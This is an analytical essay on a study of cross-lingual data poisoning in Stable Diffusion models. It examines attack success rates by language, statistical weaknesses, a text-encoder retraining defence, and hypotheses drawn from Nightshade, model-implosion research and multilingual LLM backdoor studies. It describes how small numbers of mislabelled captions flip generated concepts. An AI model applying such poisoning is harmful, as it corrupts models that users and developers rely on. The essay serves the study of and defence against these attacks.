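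According to a Waseda University news post, *A paper got accepted!*, the two researchers presented the experiment as a poster at NDSS, a security conference in San Diego, in February 2026. Their two-page abstract includes attack success rates, correlations and the results of testing a possible remedy. Waseda University also lists a longer conference paper, *Cross-Lingual Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models*, for September 2026, and a journal version is due in June 2027.

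### The attack and the prompts

The experiment simulates an attack on fine-tuning, where someone trains a finished model further on a new collection of captioned images. The attacker has added mismatched pairs to that collection. It had 100,000 clean pairs and between 0 and 1,000 poisoned ones, so at most just under 1% of the data was poisoned. The researchers trained only the U-Net, as in Nightshade, a 2024 poisoning study by Shan and colleagues.

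The experiment used four pairs of classes. Dog captions came with pictures of cats, airplane captions with cars, cat captions with horses, and panda captions with sheep. All the poisoned captions were in English, because most captions on the web are, so an attacker would not need to know Japanese to affect Japanese users.

For the test, they translated a fixed set of English prompts. The poster shows one template, with X for the concept:

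| Language | Prompt |
|---|---|
| English | a photo of X |
| Dutch | een foto van X |
| German | ein Foto von X |
| French | une photo de X |
| Italian | una foto di X |
| Spanish | una foto de X |
| Portuguese | uma foto de X |
| Indonesian | sebuah foto X |
| Turkish | bir X fotoğrafı |
| Japanese | X の写真 |

The first seven prompts all consist of an article, the word for photo, a preposition and the concept, in that order. The Indonesian prompt has no preposition, the Turkish prompt puts the concept in the middle, and the Japanese prompt puts it first. These three languages were also the most vulnerable. With a single template, it is impossible to tell how much of their vulnerability comes from the language and how much from the sentence structure.

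### How reliable the counts are

Each condition had 1,000 images, so a rate near 50% has a margin of sampling error of about 3 percentage points, and a rate near 1% has a margin of less than one point.

The classifier is a bigger source of error, since it disagreed with human inspectors in 8.8% of cases, but that is too little to explain the main result. With 100 poisoned pairs, the attack success rate (ASR) on Stable Diffusion v2 was 29.8% for Indonesian and about 0.8% for English. Even if the classifier had wrongly counted 8.8% of all the Indonesian images as successes, the true Indonesian rate would still be 21%.

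Errors could still be more common in some languages than in others. If the only labels in the dog test were "dog" and "cat", the classifier would have to label a green landscape as one or the other. English-centric models generate such irrelevant scenes more often from non-English prompts. Kakebayashi and Mori do not list the labels in the poster, and they report one agreement figure for all languages combined.

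The margins also don't account for variation between training runs. All ten languages share the same poisoned U-Net, so an unusually effective run would raise all their rates, but a second run might still change how the languages rank. The poster mentions no repeated runs.

### Results by language and model

On Stable Diffusion v2, all the other languages had a higher attack success rate than English. Indonesian and Japanese were the worst affected, and both had rates above 50% with 250 poisoned pairs, or 0.25% of the training data.

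The languages differed more on SDXL. Portuguese and Spanish were closer to English, while Indonesian, Japanese and Turkish remained highly vulnerable. The evidence is stronger because the pattern appears in two models with different text encoders and U-Nets, although all the encoders belong to the CLIP family.

In the poster's sample images, dogs also turn into cats for English prompts, but only after more poisoning than in Indonesian or Japanese. With 100 poisoned pairs, someone checking a fine-tuned model before release might generate 1,000 images from English dog prompts, find eight cats, and dismiss them as chance. In Indonesian, about 300 of the 1,000 images would be wrong.

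### The excluded concepts

Kakebayashi and Mori left out any combination of language and class that the clean model failed to draw. This was reasonable, since a concept the clean model already gets wrong cannot show whether the attack worked.

But the exclusions alone can create a difference between languages. Suppose 60% of the dog images turn into cats, 50% of the cats into horses, 20% of the pandas into sheep and 10% of the airplanes into cars, and these rates are the same in every language. The English average covers all four concepts and is 35%. If the clean model could not draw pandas or airplanes in another language, that language's average would cover only dogs and cats and would be 55%. The language would look far more vulnerable than English even though each concept was equally vulnerable in both.

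The poster does not list the excluded combinations, so it is unclear whether this happened. The researchers could rule it out by comparing the languages on the concepts that all ten kept, or by reporting each concept separately.

The cut-off matters as well. The poster does not define failure, and a concept that the clean model draws correctly in 60% of images is in a different position from one that it draws correctly in 99%. A fairer measure would use the same random seeds before and after the attack and count only the images that started out right:

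$$V_\ell=\frac{\text{images that showed the target class before and show the destination class after}}{\text{images that showed the target class before}}$$

This measure would also make most exclusions unnecessary, because a language with few correct images would stay in the average with a wide margin of error.

The abstract cites Saxon and Wang for the claim that non-English prompts can produce images of comparable quality. That is true of some models and words, but in their benchmark Stable Diffusion 2 did far worse with Japanese nouns than with English nouns. A model that weak in Japanese may well have failed on some of the four target words, or passed only narrowly.

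### What the correlations can and cannot show

To find out what the vulnerable languages have in common, Kakebayashi and Mori compared the ASR for Stable Diffusion v2 with 500 poisoned pairs to two properties of each language. The number of training samples in the language had a correlation of $r=-0.388$ with ASR ($p=0.303$), and linguistic distance from English had a correlation of $r=0.858$ ($p=0.003$). They calculated the distance with lang2vec, a tool that describes languages with features from linguistic databases, and averaged three components: syntax (such as word order), geography (where people speak the language) and ancestry.

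The poster does not state how many languages went into these calculations, but the p-values reveal it. For $n$ languages, the test statistic is

$$t=r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}}$$

With nine languages, $t$ is 4.42 for distance and −1.11 for training data, which gives the reported p-values of 0.003 and 0.30. With ten languages, the p-values would be about 0.0015 and 0.27. The missing language is presumably English, whose distance from itself is zero.

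Nine is a small number for a correlation. An approximate 95% interval comes from

$$\tanh\!\left(\operatorname{artanh}(r)\pm\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right)$$

which gives 0.45 to 0.97 for distance and −0.84 to 0.37 for training data. So there is good evidence that distance goes with vulnerability in this sample, though the link could be moderate or nearly perfect. For training data, the result is compatible with no link at all and also with a strong one, in which languages with more data are much better protected. With nine languages, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.67 in either direction to count as significant. If the true value were −0.5, a study of this size would miss it roughly three times out of four.

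The poster presents the lack of statistical significance as a sign that data size does not explain the differences, which goes too far. The counts may also cover the wrong data. Only the few Japanese captions that passed the English filter shaped the text encoder, and their number does not necessarily reflect the amount of Japanese in the full LAION-5B collection. The poster does not specify which collection the counts describe.

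#### Two groups of languages

The nine languages are also not independent cases. French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish are Romance, and Dutch and German are Germanic. The other three belong to three unrelated families and are far from English by almost any measure. The correlation may therefore reflect little more than a difference between six western European languages and three others.

Any trait that separates those groups would correlate similarly with ASR. Indonesian, Japanese and Turkish share fewer words with English, their prompts are structured differently, and the clean model probably draws their concepts less reliably. The distance score does not include these traits, although its syntax component overlaps with prompt structure.

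A better test of distance would be whether it predicts the order within the European group. The abstract contains one hint that it may not. Kakebayashi and Mori single out Portuguese and Spanish as close to English on SDXL, whereas the nearest relatives of English are Dutch and German. Portuguese and Spanish are only examples, so this is not a contradiction, but it is a reason to want the correlation for SDXL as well.

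The choice of components could also have raised the correlation by chance. lang2vec offers other distances, such as those based on the sounds of a language, and trying several combinations makes a high correlation easier to find. In its notice about the journal version, Waseda University mentions syntactic and genetic distance but no longer geographic distance. Dropping geography would make sense, since the physical distance between two countries cannot directly affect a text encoder.

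#### The panda prompts

The concept "panda", one of the four, is a useful check because the word is spelled the same in every language except Japanese, with only a capital letter added in German. The Indonesian prompt *sebuah foto panda* therefore contains the same word as the poisoned English captions.

If Indonesian prompts for pandas produced sheep much more often than English ones, the cause would have to be the rest of the prompt, because "panda" is the same word in both languages. If the Indonesian disadvantage appeared only with words such as *anjing* ("dog"), the encoding of the concept itself would be the likelier explanation. The experiment already contains the images for this comparison, but the poster combines the four concepts into one curve per language.

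### From vulnerable languages to misaligned embeddings

Kakebayashi and Mori conclude that distant languages are more susceptible "due to misaligned text embeddings". They reason that an encoder trained on English places prompts in these languages apart from the rest, which makes the image generator's processing of them fragile, and that correcting the encoder should remove the vulnerability.

All the languages use the same poisoned U-Net, so the gap between them must come from the text encoder's vectors, unless the exclusions or the classifier produced it. The open questions are which difference between the vectors matters and why it makes a concept easier to replace instead of harder.

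#### The evidence of the plot

The evidence for misalignment is a t-SNE plot for each model. Each plot has forty points, representing four target concepts in ten languages. The points for Indonesian, Japanese and Turkish each form their own cluster, while those for the European languages lie closer together.

The plots support the idea that prompts in these languages are unusual to the encoder, but they do not measure how unusual, and t-SNE does not preserve the distances between clusters. The poster has no alignment score for each language to compare with ASR. The researchers instead use the correlation between ASR and linguistic distance, assuming that distant languages are the misaligned ones.

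A separate cluster could come from a pure offset or from reduced separation between concepts, and the separation ratio would help distinguish the two. The cluster could also form only because its prompts share a template that no other language uses, which plotting several templates per language would reveal.

Because of the exclusion rule, every prompt counted in the results had already worked on the clean model, which drew a dog from the Japanese word for "dog" at least some of the time. The embeddings may have been far from the English ones on the plot, but the U-Net could still generate the right subject from them. Misalignment in this experiment must therefore be something weaker than a loss of meaning.

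The journal version may fill part of the gap. According to the notice from Waseda University, weaker alignment of the text encoder across languages is "associated with" higher success rates, which suggests the researchers have now measured alignment. That wording is more careful than "due to". But if the new analysis covers the same ten languages, alignment is one more trait that separates the same three languages from the other seven.

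#### Why the direction is surprising

Kakebayashi and Mori suggest that misalignment "may prevent the model from learning robust features" for a language. It is not obvious that misalignment should have this effect. The poisoned captions are in English, so if Japanese prompts get very different vectors, they might be expected to escape the damage.

Research on language models points towards that expectation. *Char-mander Use mBackdoor! A Study of Cross-lingual Backdoor Attacks in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) examined backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular word or phrase sets off. Attackers who poisoned the data in one language could also compromise others. The study suggests that the attack spreads because multilingual models align languages well, placing words with similar meanings close together.

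*TuBA* (2024) reports a matching result for poorly covered languages. In the language model BLOOM, backdoors planted in one or two languages carried over least to German, Russian, Japanese, Korean and Thai. *TuBA* attributes this to the absence of these languages from BLOOM's original training data. Japanese was therefore among the best protected languages in BLOOM, though it was among the worst protected in Stable Diffusion.

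Both findings can be true because the two kinds of attack differ. In a backdoor attack, the attacker trains the language model itself and needs a trigger that the model recognises in the second language. The image experiment has no separate trigger, and its text encoder is not trained on the poisoned data. Still, the comparison shows that misaligned languages are not always easier to poison. If they are easier to poison in image generators, the reason must be specific to those models. For example, weak links between foreign words and pictures may be easy to overwrite.

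### The retraining experiment

The strongest evidence comes from an attempted remedy. Before repeating the poisoning attack, Kakebayashi and Mori fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v2 on a million samples each of Indonesian and Japanese, training only the U-Net, only the text encoder, or both. The table gives the ASR with 100 poisoned pairs.

| Training before the attack | Indonesian | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
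| None | 29.8% | 24.9% |
| U-Net only | 15.6% | – |
| Text encoder only | 0.8% | 1.2% |

Training both parts was only marginally better than training the encoder alone. The paper gives an English rate of 0.8% for comparison but doesn't state whether it is for the original model or the retrained one.

The drop from 29.8% to 0.8% is far too large to be sampling error. The retrained encoder brought both languages down to about the English level, which is the best result to expect from a method that makes their prompts work like English ones. This protection is limited, because English prompts also fail when there is more poison.

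#### What each kind of training changes

The abstract does not describe the training loss. If the researchers used the usual loss for diffusion models, both kinds of training reduce the same noise-prediction error, now with Indonesian or Japanese captions, and differ only in which weights can change.

When training changes only the encoder, the U-Net still responds to vectors as it did before. The encoder can lower the loss only by mapping the Indonesian caption to vectors that already lead the U-Net to the right picture. The English caption's vectors are an obvious solution, so this training pushes the languages into alignment even though the data contains no English translation.

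When only the U-Net is trained, the Indonesian vectors don't change, so the U-Net has to learn which images they correspond to, as it did for the English vectors.

#### The objections

The most common objection to such a remedy is that it changes too much at once. A million Indonesian samples bring new pictures, new vocabulary and practice in telling concepts apart. In the version that trained only the encoder, these changes could affect the result only through the encoder's vectors, because the U-Net did not learn from the new data. This is strong evidence that the encoder's output matters, but it does not show that alignment with English is what matters, because the training may also have moved the Indonesian words for "dog" and "cat" further apart or made the encoder less sensitive to the template. The poster has no plot or score of the embeddings after retraining, so even the improvement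 in alignment is an assumption, though a reasonable one.

The U-Net result is harder to fit into the argument. Retraining the U-Net cut the ASR by about half, which is also about half of the reduction from retraining the encoder. But it left every Indonesian embedding in place, so the clusters in the plot would look the same as before. The position of the embeddings therefore cannot be the whole explanation. How well the U-Net has learned to respond to them also matters, and training on Indonesian captions improves that.

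This could reasonably still be called misalignment in a broader sense, since a U-Net that has learned Indonesian treats the two languages more alike. But using the broader sense means giving up the claim that the fault lies in the text encoder alone. It also leaves the amount of training data as a serious candidate for the underlying cause, even though the correlation had seemed to rule it out.

The comparison between the encoder and the U-Net is also not quite even, because the attack changes only the U-Net. The attack trains the U-Net on 100,000 clean pairs, presumably with mostly English captions, plus the poisoned ones. This training may erase some of whatever the U-Net had learned about Indonesian, while the encoder keeps what it learned. The encoder's advantage may thus come partly from where the model stores what it has learned. To check this, the researchers could measure how well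 the retrained U-Net draws Indonesian prompts after further training on clean data alone.

The retraining results show that changing the text encoder can greatly reduce vulnerability, at least for two languages, one model and a small dose of poison. They are much better evidence of causation than the correlations are, but they support the claim about the encoder more firmly than the narrower claim about misalignment.

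#### The cost in English

Changing the encoder also affects users who write in English. The FID for English prompts rose from 13.3 to 15.3 (lower is better), while the CLIP score, which measures how well images match the prompt, hardly changed, falling from 0.318 to 0.313. Kakebayashi and Mori call the quality well preserved, but a 15% rise in FID is not negligible.

The remedy also covers only the languages in the additional data. The abstract gives no results for Turkish after training on Indonesian and Japanese, and the researchers list having to fine-tune for each language as a limitation. They plan to work on defences that do not depend on the language.

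### Changing alignment without new images

A cleaner experiment would align the languages with translated sentences alone. It would start with a copy of the text encoder and train it on pairs of prompts, such as "a photo of a dog" and its Indonesian translation, while the U-Net stays fixed. With $\tau_0$ for the original encoder and $\tau_\varphi$ for the copy, the loss could be

$$L(\varphi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\left\|\epsilon_\theta\big(z_t,t,\tau_\varphi(p_\ell)\big)-\epsilon_\theta\big(z_t,t,\tau_0(p_{\mathrm{en}})\big)\right\|_2^2\right]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left\|\tau_\varphi(p_{\mathrm{en}})-\tau_0(p_{\mathrm{en}})\right\|_2^2\right]$$

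The first term is small when the clean U-Net predicts the same noise for the translation as for the English prompt. The noisy latents $z_t$ can come from the model's own images for English prompts, so the experiment needs no photographs or Indonesian captions. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, keeps the English vectors where they were.

Because this second term keeps the English vectors almost unchanged, and the clean and poisoned captions can all be in English, the researchers could poison the U-Net once and then test it with both encoders. Any difference in the Indonesian ASR would come from the Indonesian vectors at test time. The researchers could also align another copy of the encoder on Turkish sentences only, to test whether this kind of training protects Indonesian even without aligning it.

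Perfect alignment would necessarily remove the gap, because identical vectors lead to identical images. Results at partial alignment are more informative. The researchers could save the encoder at several stages of training and measure, at each stage, the alignment of the Indonesian prompts, the share of correct images from the clean model and the ASR. If misalignment causes the gap, the ASR should fall as alignment improves, even between stages where the clean model generates the concept equally well.

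Another test would take even less compute because it needs no training. The researchers could add the average difference between Indonesian and English vectors to an English prompt in the poisoned model, much as Struppek and colleagues did with single letters. They would have to estimate this difference from other concepts, using prompts whose tokens line up, and confirm that the clean model still draws a dog from the shifted prompt. If the shifted English prompts produced cats in far more than 0.8% of images, and random shifts of the same length did not, the language offset alone would be enough to make a concept vulnerable. If the rate stayed low, the researchers could drop the offset and move the English vectors for "dog" and "cat" closer together to see whether poor concept separation makes the attack easier.

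## Why misaligned embeddings could make a concept easier to overwrite

In the ten-language experiment, the attack used English captions but did more damage to Japanese prompts, whose embeddings appear to lie far from the English ones. Kakebayashi and Mori do not explain why the attack affected Japanese prompts at all, or why it did more harm there.

### How far poison spreads in English

*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding et al., 2023) measured how damage to one concept spreads to others. The researchers poisoned one concept in SDXL by training the model on altered pictures that taught it false associations. They then prompted the model for about 2,000 concepts and grouped these by the distance between their CLIP text embeddings and that of the poisoned concept. Synonyms usually lie within a distance of 4.8.

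| Distance from the poisoned concept | Number of concepts | Wrong images, 100 poisoned samples | 200 samples | 300 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the concept itself) | 1 | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| Over 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

An image counts as wrong here if a CLIP classifier assigns it to any concept other than the one in the prompt. This measure is broader than the attack success rate (ASR) in the ten-language experiment, which counts only images classified as the destination class. Even the clean models generated up to 8% wrong images by this measure, so the last row shows roughly no effect.

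In English, then, poisoning does less damage to concepts that lie farther from the poisoned one. Applying these numbers to Japanese would be risky, though, because Kakebayashi and Mori do not report how far their Japanese prompts lie from the English ones. Text distance also does not predict all of the damage. Shan and colleagues poisoned art styles, then prompted four models for paintings by artists known for those styles, such as Picasso for cubism, without naming the style. With 200 poisoned samples per style, at least 91% of the images were wrong in each model. They note that related phrases, such as "a dragon" and "fantasy art", can lie far apart in the text encoder's space.

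In *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v2 so that a prompt for a cat or a dog produced a particular hateful meme, and found that prompts for other things began to produce it too. They measured how similar two concepts were in the model before fine-tuning by generating 100 images of each and averaging the cosine similarity between the image embeddings. The more similar a concept was to the poisoned one, the more its images came to resemble the meme.

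This test covered only cats, dogs, trucks and aeroplanes. The researchers also measured the damage by how much the images resembled the meme, without subtracting how much they resembled it before the attack. Even without an attack, a picture of a dog may look more like a cartoon face than a picture of a truck does. Still, the finding fits the one about artists. Two prompts with quite different text embeddings can still lead the generator to similar pictures, and a change to one may then affect the other.

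The same could be true across languages. Any Japanese prompt that passed the exclusion rule produced pictures like those from its English counterpart, so the two prompts were close by Wu and colleagues' measure, however far apart their embeddings were. That would explain why the attack affects Japanese prompts at all, but not why it affects them more than the English prompts it targeted.

### Reach and margin

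A simple formula makes the puzzle more precise. Let the margin $m_\ell$ be how strongly the clean generator favours a dog over a cat when the prompt for a dog is in language $\ell$. Let the reach $r_\ell$ be how much one unit of poison lowers that preference. If the effect grows in proportion to the amount of poison $k$, the prompt switches from dog to cat at

$$k_\ell=\frac{m_\ell}{r_\ell}$$

A greater distance between the embeddings should reduce the poison's reach, which protects the language. If Japanese is still more vulnerable than English, either its margin must have shrunk by a larger factor than the reach did, or the poison must reach Japanese prompts more strongly than English ones.

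Four explanations are possible, and more than one could be true. The margin could be small because the encoder places the two concepts close together, or because the clean model already associated the prompt only weakly with the correct image. The reach could be large because there are no correct captions in the language to reinforce the old association, or because the poison affects features that many prompts share.

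### Concepts that lie too close together

If the encoder places the Indonesian words for "dog" and "cat" close together, the generator has little information to distinguish them. A small change to its weights could then switch which animal it generates.

The following linear model illustrates this but does not simulate Stable Diffusion. The generator computes a dog-over-cat score $w\cdot e$ from a prompt's embedding $e$, with weights $w=(1,-1,0)$, and draws a dog if the score is positive. Poisoning subtracts $k$ from the first weight. Training does roughly this when the poisoned captions have the embedding $(1,0,0)$, because a linear model changes its weights along the vectors it receives. Languages A and B come from the earlier toy example of misalignment, and language D is new.

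| Prompt for a dog | Embedding | Margin | Reach | Amount of poison at which it flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Language A, offset only | (1, 0, 3) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Language B, low separation | (0.55, 0.45, 3) | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| Language D, weak signal | (0.1, 0, 3) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |

For language B, the score after poisoning is $0.55(1-k)-0.45=0.10-0.55k$, which reaches zero at $k\approx0.18$. Language A has the same large offset but flips at the same point as English, because the weight on the third entry is zero. In this model, a concept is made vulnerable by lost separation, not by an offset alone.

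Language D shows that it matters how the separation is lost. Its dog and cat vectors, (0.1, 0, 3) and (0, 0.1, 3), are as close together as those of language B, but its prompt is no easier to flip than the English one. The dog vector has lost most of the feature that the poison acts on, so the reach has shrunk along with the margin. In language B, the dog vector keeps more than half of that feature but also has nearly as much of the cat feature, like the output of an encoder that recognises a furry animal but can't tell which one. A separation ratio alone would not distinguish languages B and D.

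This simplified model leaves out most of how a diffusion model works. It represents each prompt as a single vector, with no attention between token vectors and image positions and no repeated denoising. It includes only two concepts, so it cannot show whether a prompt would produce something other than those two. It also has no clean training data to counteract the poisoned data.

If this explanation is right, the gap between English and another language should be largest for pairs of concepts that the encoder places close together in that language. In Indonesian, for example, the concept of a dog might be easy to overwrite with a cat, while the concept of an aeroplane stays as robust as it is in English. The averages that Kakebayashi and Mori report cannot show whether this happens. Both of their retraining results fit the explanation. Retraining the text encoder may have separated the concepts,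 and retraining the U-Net may have raised the margin by giving more weight to whatever difference remained.

### A clean model that was already unsure

A prompt's margin can also be small when the encoder separates the concepts well, because the U-Net may have been trained on so few captions in the prompt's language that it responds to them weakly. The clean model would then draw a dog most of the time when prompted for one, but a small change to the model could alter the result.

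The starting noise varies from one image to the next, so a small margin causes occasional errors. To add this to the linear model, suppose the noise shifts each score randomly, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05. Before any poisoning, language B has a score of 0.10, and about 2% of its dog prompts produce cats. At $k=0.1$, the score falls to 0.045 and the share rises to about 18%. English prompts, with a score of 0.9, still produce almost no cats. A researcher who tested the clean model would conclude that it can draw dogs in language B, so the exclusion rule would not remove the combination.

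This explanation predicts that the gap between languages will disappear among language-concept pairs that the clean model draws equally well. The two most vulnerable languages, Indonesian and Japanese, also had low scores in Saxon and Wang's benchmark, which fits the explanation, but they differ from the European languages in many other ways. Retraining the U-Net helped, which also fits, because retraining presumably made the model better at drawing from Indonesian prompts.

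The effect of poor clean performance depends on what the clean model draws instead of the requested concept. If it draws a dog in 60% of images and a landscape in the rest, it may still strongly favour dogs over cats. Poor clean performance would therefore predict an increase in cats only if the errors already tend towards cats, or if a weak response to the prompt makes the output easier to change in any direction. Overall accuracy does not distinguish these cases.

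### No correct captions to hold the old link in place

Poisoned captions compete with correct ones during training. When poisoned examples weaken the link between the English word "dog" and images of dogs, correctly captioned images strengthen it again. The clean data contains few, if any, such examples for the Japanese word for dog.

About 0.1% of the captions in a widely used training collection contain "dog", according to Shan and colleagues. If the 100,000 clean pairs in the ten-language experiment were similar, English might get support from roughly 100 correct captions with the word. The same number of poisoned pairs raised the Indonesian ASR to almost 30%.

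There is good evidence that such captions matter. When Shan and colleagues trained a model from scratch, the number of poisoned samples needed for a 90% success rate rose in proportion to the number of correct samples related to the concept, and was about 2% of that number. In a separate test of 15 objects, the rarer ones were easier to poison. The frequency of related words predicted this better than the frequency of the word itself, so correct captions for "puppy" apparently help to protect "dog".

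Captions from an earlier round of training seem to protect a concept much less than captions in the current training data. The model trained from scratch was trained on an average of 2,260 correct samples per concept, and 500 mislabelled pictures made 77% of its images wrong. The pretrained models had been trained on about 986,000 per concept, over 400 times as many, yet 750 mislabelled pictures made 85% of their images wrong. The comparison is rough because these models differ in other ways. It is relevant to the ten-language experiment because the current training data there were presumably mostly English.

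Wu and colleagues provide a more direct test. Their first fine-tuning data contained only poisoned pairs, with no correct examples to preserve any concept, so even prompts for trucks and aeroplanes began to produce the meme. When they added one correctly labelled picture of a dog to the data for an attack on cats, prompts for dogs produced the correct images again, and so did prompts for aeroplanes and trucks.

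That last result is also a problem for this explanation. If one correct picture of a dog can protect aeroplanes, a hundred correct English captions about dogs should also protect the Japanese word. For the Japanese word to be easier to overwrite, the poison must spread across languages more readily than the protection does. This could happen if the two sets of captions are worded differently, for instance if the poisoned ones are short and uniform like the test prompts while the correct ones are long and varied.

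If missing captions are the cause, the gap should close when English also lacks correct captions, or when the fine-tuning data include enough correct Japanese captions about dogs. Kakebayashi and Mori added Indonesian and Japanese data only before the attack, so their results don't show what happens when a model is trained on correct and poisoned captions together.

### Features that many prompts share

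The prompts "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a truck" share most of their words, so a poisoned caption can change how the generator responds to the shared part. The output for any prompt with the same feature would then shift in the same direction.

This could make an offset dangerous after all. In the linear model, let the third entry now stand for a feature that is weak in English prompts and strong in language A, such as a resemblance to short photo captions. The English prompt for a dog becomes (1, 0, 0.5), while the prompt in language A remains (1, 0, 3). The poisoned captions have the same vector as the English prompt and subtract $k$ times that vector from the weights. Suppose the correct captions are longer, lack the photo feature and restore the first weight completely. The weights are then

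$$w=(1,\,-1,\,-0.5k)$$

The English score is $1-0.25k$, which reaches zero at $k=4$. The score in language A is $1-1.5k$, which reaches zero at $k\approx0.67$, a sixth of the English amount. Language A separates dogs from cats as well as English does, but the correct captions have repaired the damage that most affects the English score and not the damage that most affects the score in language A. Missing captions and shared features thus combine to make the concept easier to overwrite in language A. Other clean training captions with the photo feature would reduce this effect.

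There is fairly strong evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, in which the template's wording carries the change. Shan and colleagues normally used the same template for every object, yet the 1,929 most distant concepts hardly changed. Wu and colleagues also used one template, but no clean data, and found damage everywhere. The results probably differ because the ordinary captions in clean data keep a common English phrase tied to its usual meaning.

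Results across the ten languages suggest that the word "photo" or "foto" does not carry the poison. The Indonesian prompt shares this word with the prompts in the six western European languages, but Indonesian does not behave like them. Japanese is not the least affected language, even though its prompt shares no words with the English one. The shared feature would have to be more abstract, such as a direction in the embeddings that unfamiliar text has in common with some English captions. No measurement so far has shown that such a direction exists.

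If the attack works through a shared feature, it should also affect concepts that nobody poisoned. For example, after an attack that makes prompts for dogs produce cats, Indonesian prompts for guitars should also begin to produce cats. If only the dog prompts change, this explanation is probably wrong.

### The analysis of model implosion

All four explanations concern one concept at a time. Poisoning hundreds of concepts at once causes a different failure, in which the model loses the ability to draw even concepts that were not attacked and may produce incoherent images. *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2024) offers a theory of this collapse, which it calls model implosion.

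#### Matching two graphs

They start from the cross-attention layers and simplify them by treating training as a matching problem between two graphs, which are networks of points joined by weighted lines. The points are text embeddings in the first graph and image embeddings in the second, and the weight of each line shows how similar its two points are. The model has to match every text point to an image point, using the training pairs as examples of correct matches.

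Two kinds of information help with this. A text and an image may already resemble each other in a shared embedding space. The relations within each graph should also correspond, so if two images are similar, their captions should be similar too. Poisoned pairs conflict with both. For $N$ training pairs of an image $x_i$ and a caption $y_i$, Ding and colleagues combine the conflicts into a score called Alignment Difficulty:

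$$\mathrm{AD}=\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i}D_{\mathrm{img:txt}}(x_i,y_i)+\frac{1-\alpha}{N^2}\sum_{i,k}\left|D_{\mathrm{img}}(x_i,x_k)-D_{\mathrm{txt}}(y_i,y_k)\right|$$

The first term is the average distance between an image and its caption. The second compares the distance between two images with the distance between their captions. All distances are cosine distances between CLIP embeddings, scaled between 0 and 1. The weight $\alpha$ is 0.8 in the main results.

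The theorem assumes that different concepts are perfectly separated, with a distance of 1 between any two in both graphs and 0 within a concept. Under that assumption, some arrangement of the poisoned data makes the difficulty rise with the number of poisoned concepts. The link between this rising difficulty and implosion is a conjecture. When the difficulty exceeds what the model can learn, the model matches a caption to a weighted average of several images, which may not correspond to any meaningful picture.

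#### The experiments

To test the theory, Ding and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of Stable Diffusion on 50,000 pairs, with 40 poisoned pairs for each attacked concept. The table shows results for concepts they did not attack. An image counts as accurate if its CLIP similarity to the prompt exceeds a threshold that 90% of images from the clean version 1.5 pass.

| Poisoned concepts | Alignment Difficulty | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | SDXL |
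|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.441 | 90.0% | 91.2% | 88.2% |
| 100 | 0.470 | 65.6% | 85.4% | 56.5% |
| 250 | 0.515 | 43.5% | 82.7% | 52.0% |
| 500 | 0.592 | 34.0% | 74.0% | 47.4% |

Accuracy falls as difficulty rises in all three models, and training from scratch gave the same pattern. The mild decline for version 2.1 is misleading because many of its images were single blocks of colour. With 100 poisoned concepts, the share of its images that passed a visual quality test had already dropped from 95% to 29%.

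The difficulty score is a good indicator of the damage but doesn't determine it. The three models had the same training data and therefore the same difficulty, but their results differed widely. In another test, the researchers altered pictures slightly instead of mislabelling them. With 500 concepts poisoned in this way, version 1.5 had a difficulty of 0.465 and 56.6% accuracy over all concepts. With 100 concepts poisoned by mislabelled pictures, it had a slightly higher difficulty (0.470) but better accuracy (65.4%). The rise in difficulty comes entirely from the first term of the formula, while the second term falls slightly, so the experiments give little support to the part of the formula about relations between concepts.

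Implosion requires a large vocabulary. When eight classes in a ten-class dataset were poisoned, the model still generated the other two correctly 87.4% of the time. *Awakening the Hydra* (2026), which builds on the same theory, links implosion to poisoned concepts whose cross-attention maps overlap.

#### What it might imply for other languages

Ding and colleagues did not test languages. Their score cannot directly explain the ten-language results because it depends only on the training data, which were the same for all ten languages. The experiment also contained too little poison to raise the score much. With one poisoned concept, the increase is at most about $\alpha$ times the poisoned share of the data. For 1,000 poisoned pairs among 101,000, that limit is 0.008, compared with a starting value of 0.441 in Ding and colleagues' data. They emphasise that an attack on a single concept can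 succeed without making the training data harder to learn.

The theory still suggests a hypothesis about poorly aligned languages, though this inference goes beyond the paper. Suppose a model learned from captions in a language where any two concepts are 0.1 apart instead of 1, while their images remain 1 apart. The second term of the formula would contain a mismatch of 0.9 for every pair of different concepts, even if all the captions were correct. The language would start out in the tangled state that poisoning creates in English. If the conjecture about averaging also holds for such a language, each prompt would depend on the images of several concepts, and a change to one concept would spread to the others.

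There are three reasons to doubt this. First, Alignment Difficulty measures how hard it is to learn a set of associations, and false associations might also be hard to learn in a language where correct ones are. Second, imploded models produce noise or blocks of colour, whereas Indonesian prompts for dogs produced recognisable cats. Third, because a large offset shrinks cosine distances, the formula would give language A a high difficulty even though its embeddings separate dogs from cats well.

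### Measurements that would tell the explanations apart

Four measurements would help separate the explanations. The table lists what each explanation predicts if it is the only cause of the gap between English and Indonesian after an attack that makes the model generate cats when prompted for dogs.

| Measurement | Concepts too close together | Clean model already unsure | No correct captions | Shared features |
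|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare pairs of concepts by their separation in Indonesian | Larger gap for closer pairs | No pattern at equal clean accuracy | No pattern | No pattern |
| Compare only concepts with equal clean accuracy | Gap can remain | Gap disappears | Gap remains | Gap remains |
| Remove correct English "dog" captions from the fine-tuning data | Gap remains | Gap remains | Gap closes | Gap may shrink |
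| Prompt for unrelated concepts in Indonesian | Little change | Change only where the clean model is weak | Random errors, with no preference for cats | Cats appear for many concepts |

The first two comparisons can use Kakebayashi and Mori's existing images and embeddings from the clean encoder, but four pairs of concepts are too few to show a reliable pattern, so a new study should include several dozen. The measure of separation should also include the part of each embedding that the English poison affects, because languages B and D in the linear model have the same separation but different vulnerability.

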